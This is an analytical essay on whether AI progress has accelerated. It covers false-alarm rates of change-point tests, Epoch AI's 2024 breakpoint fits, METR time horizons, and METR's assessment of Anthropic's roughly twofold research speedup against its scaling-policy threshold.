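Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently sped up, and its method detects 90% of real accelerations. In 100 such situations, progress has sped up in 20, and the method raises an alarm in 18 of them. With a 38% false-alarm rate, it also raises about 30 alarms in the other 80. Only 18 of the roughly 48 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 37% chance that progress has sped up.

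The absence of an alarm is more informative. It lowers the chance of an acceleration from 20% to about 4% if the power is 90%, but power is unlikely to be that high on real data in the first months after a change.

The value of an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate and on how likely an acceleration seemed beforehand. The next table keeps the power at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Chance the alarm is real, if 5% beforehand | If 20% beforehand | If 50% beforehand |
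|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | 29% | 63% |
| 38% | 11% | 37% | 70% |
| 14% | 25% | 62% | 87% |
| 5% | 49% | 82% | 95% |

In the company's case, cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% raises the chance that an alarm is right from 37% to 82%. A stricter rule would normally miss more real accelerations too, but that would offset only part of the gain. If the rule detected only 60% of real accelerations, an alarm would still be right 75% of the time.

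Repeated checks can raise the chance of a false alarm. If the 38% false alarm rate applies to a single check, the chance of at least one false alarm in four checks is between 38% and 85%, depending on how much data the checks share.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the slope has risen, which is not enough to identify a runaway feedback loop. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, such local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion.

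### Adding a second signal

Ho and colleagues recommend using their method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Suppose the company adds a second signal with the same 90% power and 38% false-alarm rate, and the two signals' errors are independent. If both raise an alarm, the chance of an acceleration is 58%, compared with 37% for one alarm alone. If only one does, the chance falls to 9%, below the original 20%. A single good second signal would help more than several poor ones. One with 60% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the 37% to 88% if it also raised an alarm.

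These gains shrink quickly if the signals share their errors. Suppose that when the first signal gives a false alarm, the second does too 70% of the time instead of 38%, and that true alarms coincide 95% of the time. If both signals then give an alarm, the chance of an acceleration is only 45%. The ECI and the time horizon could easily be related in this way, given how much they overlap.

Some errors in the time horizon and the ECI have different causes. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI, which could make the time horizon jump without affecting the ECI. But a signal that doesn't come from benchmarks, such as pretraining loss or direct evidence of how much research AI is doing, would more likely be independent.

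Such evidence tends to be private and harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company information, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Ambiguous evidence can still be useful if it is independent. A finding that is only twice as likely when progress has sped up would raise the company's probability of a speedup from 37% to 54%.

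## What public data show about the 2024 acceleration

On most public measures, AI progress sped up during 2024. This is the best real test of the change-point methods because it is the only acceleration with public data covering a few years before the change and more than a year after it. The methods do detect it, but its estimated date, size and shape depend on choices that the data can't settle. A careful observer probably could not have confirmed it before mid-2025.

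### Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis

In December 2025 Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to the ECI's frontier series. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend between them, and 8 April 2024 fit best. To extend the data back to December 2021, Epoch relaxed its usual rules, which exclude models released before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. The resulting dataset had 149 models, 17 of which had set a record.

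| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bent line had a lower AIC than a straight line (43.6 versus 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 versus 50.4). Epoch AI converted the BIC gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise a 20% prior probability of an acceleration to 59%.

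The intervals come from resampling the data with replacement and refitting. Of 2,000 resamples of the frontier records, 90% favoured the bent line by AIC and roughly 80% by BIC, so the bend doesn't depend on one or two models. Resampling can't give a false-alarm rate, because the resampled series contain whatever bend the original had, real or accidental. A ratio interval that excludes 1 is not a test for a bend either, because the search picks the date where the bend looks largest and would seldom return a ratio near 1 even from a straight trend.

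### What the search for a date costs

The AIC figures are enough for a rough test. Subtracting the penalties (4 for the straight line, 8 for the bent one) leaves 44.8 and 35.6. The difference, 9.2, is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the bend.

If someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance, the statistic of 9.2 would be far above the usual cut-off of 3.84. Because the date was found by searching, the p-value needs Davies's correction, which uses √9.2, or about 3.03, as the largest test statistic. In theory, the statistic's total variation is about 3 when the search for a bend covers the middle 80% of evenly spaced dates. The corrected p-value is then 0.12% + 0.60%, or about 0.7%.

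Two more corrections matter in a series this short. The noise level is estimated from only 17 points, which makes large test statistics more common by chance. The residuals around the bent line also have an estimated autocorrelation of about 0.2, and such estimates tend to be too low in short series.

| Assumptions | Chance that a straight trend would show so large an upward bend |
|---|---|
| Date named in advance, noise level known | 0.1% |
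| Date found by searching | 0.7% |
| Noise level also estimated from the 17 points | 2% |
| 30% of each deviation carries over to the next record | roughly 9% |

The evidence from this series is therefore moderate. It would pass a conventional test if the records' errors are independent, but not if they are even mildly correlated.

The early scores are also much noisier than the later ones. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for three-quarters of the squared error around the bent line. With separate lines fitted to the nine records before the first reasoning models and the eight since, the typical scatter is 4.2 points in the first group and 1.3 in the second. Epoch AI itself urges caution about estimates from before 2023, and the slope before reasoning models depends heavily on them. Starting the series with GPT-4 in March 2023 would cut that slope from 8.3 points a year to 3.1 and make the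 acceleration look more than twice as large. But this would exaggerate the acceleration, because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date and a high starting point flattens the earlier slope.

### Similar results from other fits

Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real scores as well as simulated ones. It put the break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the index's original scale. The ratio of 1.95 was below their threshold of 2, so the one widely accepted acceleration in the data did not set off the alarm. Ho notes that the data stopped at 17 November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro set a new record the next day, but adding it to Epoch AI's series hardly changes the slope ratio. Both analyses use nearly the same scores, so their agreement on the date of the break is not independent confirmation.

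The first published hint of the acceleration came from METR's time horizon data in March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". In its 19 March announcement, METR added that fitting the trend only to 2024 and 2025 models would move the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

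A later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes o3, OpenAI's reasoning model released in April 2025. The length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 207 days over the whole period and every 143 days for the 2024 models. o3 was above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. That is good evidence against the long-run trend, but one high score isn't enough to tell whether the slope became steeper, there was a jump, or o3 was unusually good. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

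METR's revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, released on 29 January 2026, made the 2024 acceleration look larger. The estimated doubling time since the start of 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate for the whole period stayed at 196. Part of the difference comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimated time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the doubling time is 147 days on the old tasks and 116 on the new ones.

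The revision may also have exaggerated the acceleration. METR could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it kept their old estimates in the long trend. Lowering GPT-4's estimate but not GPT-3.5's makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards. If the new tasks would have lowered the oldest models' estimates too, some of the apparent acceleration comes from mixing the old and new suites. METR thinks the new suite is better overall but describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

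Epoch AI fitted a trend to the older time-horizon data and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. This change is much smaller than the one in the ECI and came six months later, although the two series share many of the same models.

### Four metrics and eight curves

By April 2026, Epoch AI had enough data to compare curves by their forecasts. It tried a straight line, a line with an automatically chosen bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves. The steepest smooth curve was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The table shows where each series of forecasts began.

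| Metric | What it covers | First fits use data to | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Questions from several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No sign of it |

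On the first three metrics, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result also held on the other versions of the data, which help keep frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress.

This is stronger evidence than the December fit, because a bend produced by chance should not help predict later scores. But it does not amount to three independent confirmations, because the mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock competition exam, all of which also feed into the ECI. Epoch AI also chose the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models with hindsight; an analyst in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to.

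### Jump, bend or smooth curve

The table below uses Epoch AI's published scores to make another comparison, which Epoch AI did not report. Each row shows a different trend shape fitted to the same 17 records, ending in November 2025, and extended to 9 June 2026. On that day Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The two fits with a jump place it on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

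| Shape | AIC | Implied score in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 10.9 points a year | 48.8 | 156.9 |
| Jump of 7.1 points, slope unchanged at 8.8 | 44.2 | 156.0 |
| Smooth curve (quadratic), slope rising from 6 to 16 | 46.1 | 163.4 |
| Bend on 8 April 2024, slope 8.3 then 15.5 | 43.6 | 162.9 |
| Jump of 4.7 points, slope 8.3 then 13.5 | 43.0 | 161.1 |

In December 2025, a pure jump fit the data almost as well as the bent line, with an AIC only 0.6 higher, so the data could not yet show that the pace had changed for good. Scores from the next six months fit the pure jump poorly. GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost seven points above its projection in April, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 6.5 points above it. Epoch AI re-estimated some older scores during this period, but the scores of recent record-holders changed by about a point at most, which is too little to explain the gaps.

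The other three shapes all fall inside Claude Fable 5's interval. The bend and the smooth curve differ by half a point in June 2026 and would differ by about four points in June 2027, so another year of data might be enough to tell them apart if nothing else changes the trend first. For now, it is reasonable to say that the slope rose, but whether it rose suddenly remains open.

The rise could also be temporary. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it. On a logarithmic scale a product becomes a sum, so the trend is steep while reasoning improves quickly and flattens when those gains run out. The paper suggests that reasoning might plateau soon, after which exponential progress would need new breakthroughs to continue.

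Public scores had not shown such a plateau by June 2026. The ECI record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI also describes the rise since the first reasoning models as linear, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The burst may still end, but it has lasted 21 months, which is long enough to matter to anyone planning a year ahead.

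All of these fits use the older version of the index. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to its *Our latest work*. Repeating the December 2025 analysis with those estimates would be a useful check, especially if it gave the noisy early models less weight.

### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning models

The best-fitting break comes five months before the release of o1-preview, and the 90% interval for the break date ends 24 days before that release. The date is much less certain than this interval suggests, so it does not rule out reasoning models as the cause.

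Moving the bend to o1-preview's release date, 12 September 2024, worsens the fit by 2.4, while removing the bend entirely worsens it by 9.2. By the usual standard, a date is compatible with the data if it worsens the fit by less than 3.84. The release date is therefore a plausible date for the bend, although it falls outside the resampling interval.

A joined line also tends to put the bend too early when the data jump, because it can't step up to the new level and has to start rising beforehand. In the table's last row, the later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one in about October 2023. A fit that has to join the two lines will put the bend somewhere between October 2023 and September 2024, a range that includes April 2024.

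The long lull after GPT-4 also pulls the estimated breakpoint toward early 2024, because a bent line fits best when its corner is near the end of the lull, whatever caused the faster progress afterwards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, more than three times as long as any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after the lull ended in February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

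Some evidence suggests that reasoning models were not the only cause of the acceleration. The average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models combines two very different years. Their best score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. About 3.5 of those 11.1 points came by June 2024, before any reasoning model was public. Other developers may have been catching up with an exceptional model. Better training data, or reinforcement learning in models that did not yet produce long chains of reasoning, could also have contributed.

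Epoch AI acknowledges that its label covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning after pretraining, more computing power spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. A trend line can't show how much each of these contributed. Release dates also lag behind training methods, since a developer must have been using a method for some time before the model came out. Because the date of the break is uncertain by more than a year, it can suggest which causes to investigate but can't be used to choose between two that are five months apart.

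### Whether the gain is confined to tasks with automatic checks

The three metrics that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks. Developers have targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

WeirdML seems to support this, but only weakly. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A program still scores the result, so the benchmark differs mainly in its restricted setting, which developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. By the earlier estimate for the ECI, one year of earlier data would leave the old slope too uncertain to detect a rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The comparison would therefore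 probably have favored a straight line on WeirdML even if the rate of progress had nearly doubled.

Kwa and colleagues offer some evidence in the other direction. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on both. But even the messy tasks were scored automatically, so this comparison covers only some of the differences between benchmarks and ordinary work.

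*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) comes closer to measuring hard-to-check work by using thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market. The length of task that frontier models could manage doubled about every 2.7 months, and a steady trend fitted the data reasonably well. Fast progress is therefore not limited to work that a computer can grade. But the study does not test for a break in 2024, and a fast trend shows an acceleration only if an earlier trend was slower, so it remains unknown whether progress on hard-to-check work sped up that year.

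### When anyone could have known

One can cut off the ECI series after each record and repeat the test for an upward bend, correcting for searching and for the short series. The corrected p-value was about 30% after o1 in December 2024 and 12% after o3 in April 2025. It fell to 6% with o3-pro in June and 4% with GPT-5 in August. A careful observer who tested the trend once could therefore have reported an acceleration in the summer of 2025, 14 to 16 months after the fitted break and 9 to 11 months after the first reasoning models.

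That date is optimistic because the replay uses scores that Epoch AI estimated in December 2025, partly from benchmarks that did not exist a year earlier, and assumes independent errors. Someone testing after every release would also have needed a stricter cut-off, and so would have waited longer. Nobody could have run this test in summer 2025 anyway, because Ho and colleagues had not yet published the method behind the index.

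| Date | What became public or possible | Time since the fitted break |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | First reasoning models | 5 months |
| 19 March 2025 | METR's remark that the trend may have accelerated | 11 months |
| August 2025 | Corrected test on the ECI would pass 5% | 16 months |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis | 20 months |
| 29 January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | almost 22 months |
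| 16 April 2026 | Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts | 24 months |

A straight-line forecast would have been fairly accurate at first. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible date for the forecast, and found that it only slightly underestimated the next year's models. For several months, an observer who ignored the reasoning models would therefore have had little reason to think the forecast was wrong.

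*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post, suggests that other AI news had overshadowed the January update. Even after the update, Cotra still thought it ambiguous whether the recent trend was faster than the old one. The old trend implied that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be a little under 20 hours, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Doubling every 89 days from Claude Opus 4.5, the rate in Time Horizon 1.1, would have given more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

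## Live monitoring at Anthropic, and what outsiders concluded

Outsiders could not have confirmed the 2024 acceleration before mid-2025. A developer has more information, including scores for unreleased models and its staff's knowledge of what changed in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published readings from its own monitor since April 2026, when it reported a bend in its trend and attributed the bend to human research. By November it had told investors that it met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration, and METR had spent eleven weeks studying how large the acceleration was.

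### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic introduced the monitor in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's tests and risks. The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, follows the method of Ho and colleagues. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. A single fit puts them all on one scale, but few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the external ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

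Anthropic tests for an acceleration by building a frontier series from each model's best configuration and fitting two straight segments to it. It repeated the calculation with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best-fitting break, and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. Anthropic later fitted one straight line through its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Suppose a second segment leaves this line T years before Mythos Preview and ends at that model's score. The slope ratio is then

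1 + 5.8/(13.6 × T).

| Time from the break to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

The same 5.8 points can look like a modest acceleration or a very large one, depending on how many months the analyst spreads them over. If that one score were off by up to three points in either direction, the true ratio for a two-month segment could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9.

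Anthropic acknowledged that the score's error bars were large because most of its benchmarks were too easy for the new model. The bars may still have been too narrow, because Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary too little. For a simple average of independent scores, the spread across 80% subsets is only half the true standard error. Anthropic mentions no correction for this in the system card.

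Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This is a sensible way to look for false alarms, but a history of eight frontier models allows only a few such refits. If four refits gave no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 50%.

### Opus 4.7 near the old line

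Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, scored only about 1.0 point above the old trend line, well within the margin of error. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it was not a new record and did not affect the slope ratio. The test therefore excluded a result that seemed to show progress continuing at its old pace.

Opus 4.7 was weaker evidence for that than it seemed, because Mythos is a larger class of model. The Opus score showed that Anthropic's smaller models had stayed on trend, but not what would happen to the company's best ones. The data in the spring of 2026 fit both a one-off gain from a larger model and a lasting change of slope. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

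### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had steepened but denied that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains, who said AI had not helped them significantly. The company could not publish the details because they would have revealed its research.

Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would appear in its successors. This is correct, but it limits the test, because by the time the slope shows how much a model has sped up research, the company has already used that model to build the next one.

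In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic admitted a selection bias, because it had followed up only on positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

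Anthropic's remaining argument was that its staff's productivity gain was too small to double overall progress. Staff put their own gain at about fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds it up by only about 1.3 times.

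That conversion is open to dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which a far smaller productivity gain is enough to double the pace of progress. The model assumes that better algorithms and larger training runs each supplied half of past progress. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and experimental computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, tripling that rate takes a ninefold gain in labour. Cotra puts the required gain at four to nine times at the start of an acceleration, and perhaps ten times after several months, as the easier ideas run out. The same productivity figures could therefore mean a small acceleration or nearly a doubling.

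Anthropic's public position changed little over the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's ability to speed up internal research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That phrase combines separate conditions, so the pace of progress could double for a few months, or because of hiring, without meeting all of them.

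The estimates were rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model, Anthropic's smallest class.

### METR's eleven weeks of access

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment and published its results on 5 November.

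| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at its earlier pace. The overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the METR team was not unanimous about it.

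The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which seem to matter at least as much. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

This is a practical example of Lewis's objection about capability scales, which matters most near the frontier, where few benchmarks are hard enough to pin down the scale. An analyst who saw only the AECI scores could not rule out that the pace of progress had barely changed.

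Bot Mutiny gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later gains look too large. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make the comparison misleading. METR also listed an unusually slow period before late 2025 as a reason the true acceleration might be smaller, and the fact that research was closer to being automated as a reason it might be larger.

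### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in the first months of the acceleration, in late 2025.

If progress was about equally fast in late 2025 and late 2026, these findings imply that AI's contribution grew as other contributions shrank. That is possible, but a trend line can't show it, so METR's case for this shift must rest on other evidence.

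Most of that evidence is secret, because METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic said the aim was to remove information that could help other developers speed up. METR could report that a redaction mattered and describe in general terms what it covered, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor, while another said AI had made it practical to try many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

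METR also reported weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

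Despite all this, METR's overall judgement deserves more weight than the AECI ratio alone. The team saw measures of training that do not depend on the benchmark scale, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm an existing view. But outsiders cannot check how strongly the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2 rather than one near 1.4.

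### A jump, a new slope or both

Mythos Preview was a larger model than its predecessors, so its high score might have been a one-off jump. Mowshowitz thinks this is a valid reading of the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out.

The trend since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year on METR's graph, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. If the slope changed in October 2025, the gap to the old trend should have grown by about 14 points a year, which is why later models matter so much here.

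| Explanation | Gap to the old trend in April 2026 | Gap in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 6 points with Mythos Preview | 6 | 6 |
| Change of slope in October 2025 | 7 | 14 |

In April the two explanations predicted almost the same score, so Anthropic's slope test could not distinguish between them. By October the predictions differed by about 8 points, which is large compared with the scatter of about 3 points in Epoch AI's frontier series. According to Brinsa, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

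The change may still have included a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's published graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and let the slope change as well. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if that slope began ten weeks after an early version of the model. A jump therefore explains some of the apparent acceleration, but less than half. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

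The later Opus models are also evidence against the view that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Opus 4.7 was on the old trend line in the spring, but by September Opus 5.5 was close to the Mythos trend. dprkay fitted a slope of 34.8 points a year to the Opus models. That is steeper than the Mythos trend and cannot last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. One possible reason for the steep slope is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Some of the recent gain in Opus models may therefore come from catching up with the larger models.

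dprkay also points out that the error bars are wide enough for the true scores to form a single straight line or a smooth curve. The jump, the bend and the curve all remain possible descriptions. The most that the graph supports is that Anthropic's best models in October were well above where the old trend would have put them.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI

After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepting that Anthropic had sped up but questioning whether this was new.

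When nostalgebraist separated the ECI by company, the industry-wide acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup that year, but the slope of their trend roughly doubled in late 2025, a change that looked much like OpenAI's earlier one. If each company's slope doubled once, at different times, Anthropic might have gotten the same gain from training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later than OpenAI.

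In nostalgebraist's account, one company doubled its pace and then another did, so no company has sped up fourfold. This matters because people have taken the two accelerations as a sign that a feedback loop is gaining strength. They would suggest that if the whole frontier had doubled its pace twice, making progress four times as fast as in 2023.

A frontier series tracks only the leading company, so it hides a speedup at any other company until that company takes the lead. Suppose company A leads by 5 points and gains 15 points a year, while company B has just sped up from 15 points a year to 29. B gains 14 points a year on A and overtakes it after about four months. The frontier's growth then jumps from 15 to 29 points a year, although neither company's pace changes at that moment. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's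 tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

Public scores are consistent with nostalgebraist's account. The public ECI record kept rising at about 15 points a year until June 2026, with no sign of a second industry-wide acceleration. METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers is also lower than its figure for Anthropic, as expected if Anthropic were partly catching up.

The claim that Anthropic did not speed up in 2024 is less certain. Anthropic's frontier series had only eight models up to Opus 4.6, and few of them came before the 2024 change. By the earlier estimates, a record this short could easily hide a real doubling. If Anthropic did speed up somewhat in 2024, the change in late 2025 was its second.

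The timing is another difficulty for nostalgebraist's argument, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the date METR used for the change. But the argument is about large-scale reinforcement learning, and a company can release its first reasoning model well before it commits most of its computing power to that method.

METR's finding about training compute is also consistent with the argument, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the usual rate. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share is already so large that it may be impossible to double again. If a growing share caused the acceleration, progress should slow once the share stops growing.

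According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on training compute in each area and metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning, all of which bear directly on this question. METR's view that non-AI factors were important in late 2025 is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began, but the two disagree about what has sustained it since.

Cotra gives a reason to expect AI's role to be growing. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so a company needs ever more research effort to keep up the new pace, and it can't hire people quickly enough. But the industry's faster pace after 2024 lasted 21 months, and AI agents could do little research for much of that time. A steady doubling is therefore possible without much help from AI, at least for a while.

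On the published evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as good as METR's for the change in late 2025. It is weaker for the autumn of 2026, when METR could see the inputs to training and still judged that AI caused most of the speedup. More data could distinguish between the two explanations, because reinforcement learning should give Anthropic a steady or slower pace, while a strengthening feedback loop should make the trend steeper again. By the earlier formula, a further 50% rise in the pace would take 10 months or more to confirm.

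### Models that outsiders cannot test

The case against a single jump depends on models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not run these models, and Brinsa explains that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access. The scores therefore come from Anthropic's own tests, mostly on its own benchmarks.

Unreleased models have an advantage for measuring the pace of progress. A developer may hold back a finished model for safety checks or commercial reasons, so release dates are a noisy record of when the developer reached a given capability. METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, so unreleased models can be placed on a timeline too.

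Dating some models by public release and others by internal availability can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose an analyst dated the older models by public release and the newest by internal availability, two months before release. A gain that took 12 months would seem to have taken 10, and the recent slope would be 20% too steep. Using internal dates for every model avoids the error.

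Selection can also matter, because developers train many versions of a model and release few of them. If a company includes every strong internal version in its recent data but only released models in its older data, recent models get more chances to set a record by luck. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph share dates with public ones and are probably different versions of them. The scores within each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace, so this effect looks small.

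Some checks would not reveal research secrets. Anthropic could let an outside evaluator run a few unreleased models on public benchmarks, or commit in advance to the index's benchmarks. If an unreleased model scores far above the old trend and is later released, others can also test whether its score holds up on benchmarks Anthropic did not choose.

### An uncertain ratio and a threshold of 2

The size of the ratio matters because Anthropic uses a twofold acceleration as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to growth in computing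 power or other inputs.

In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation, and recommended reporting indicators that would change earlier. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes.

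In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

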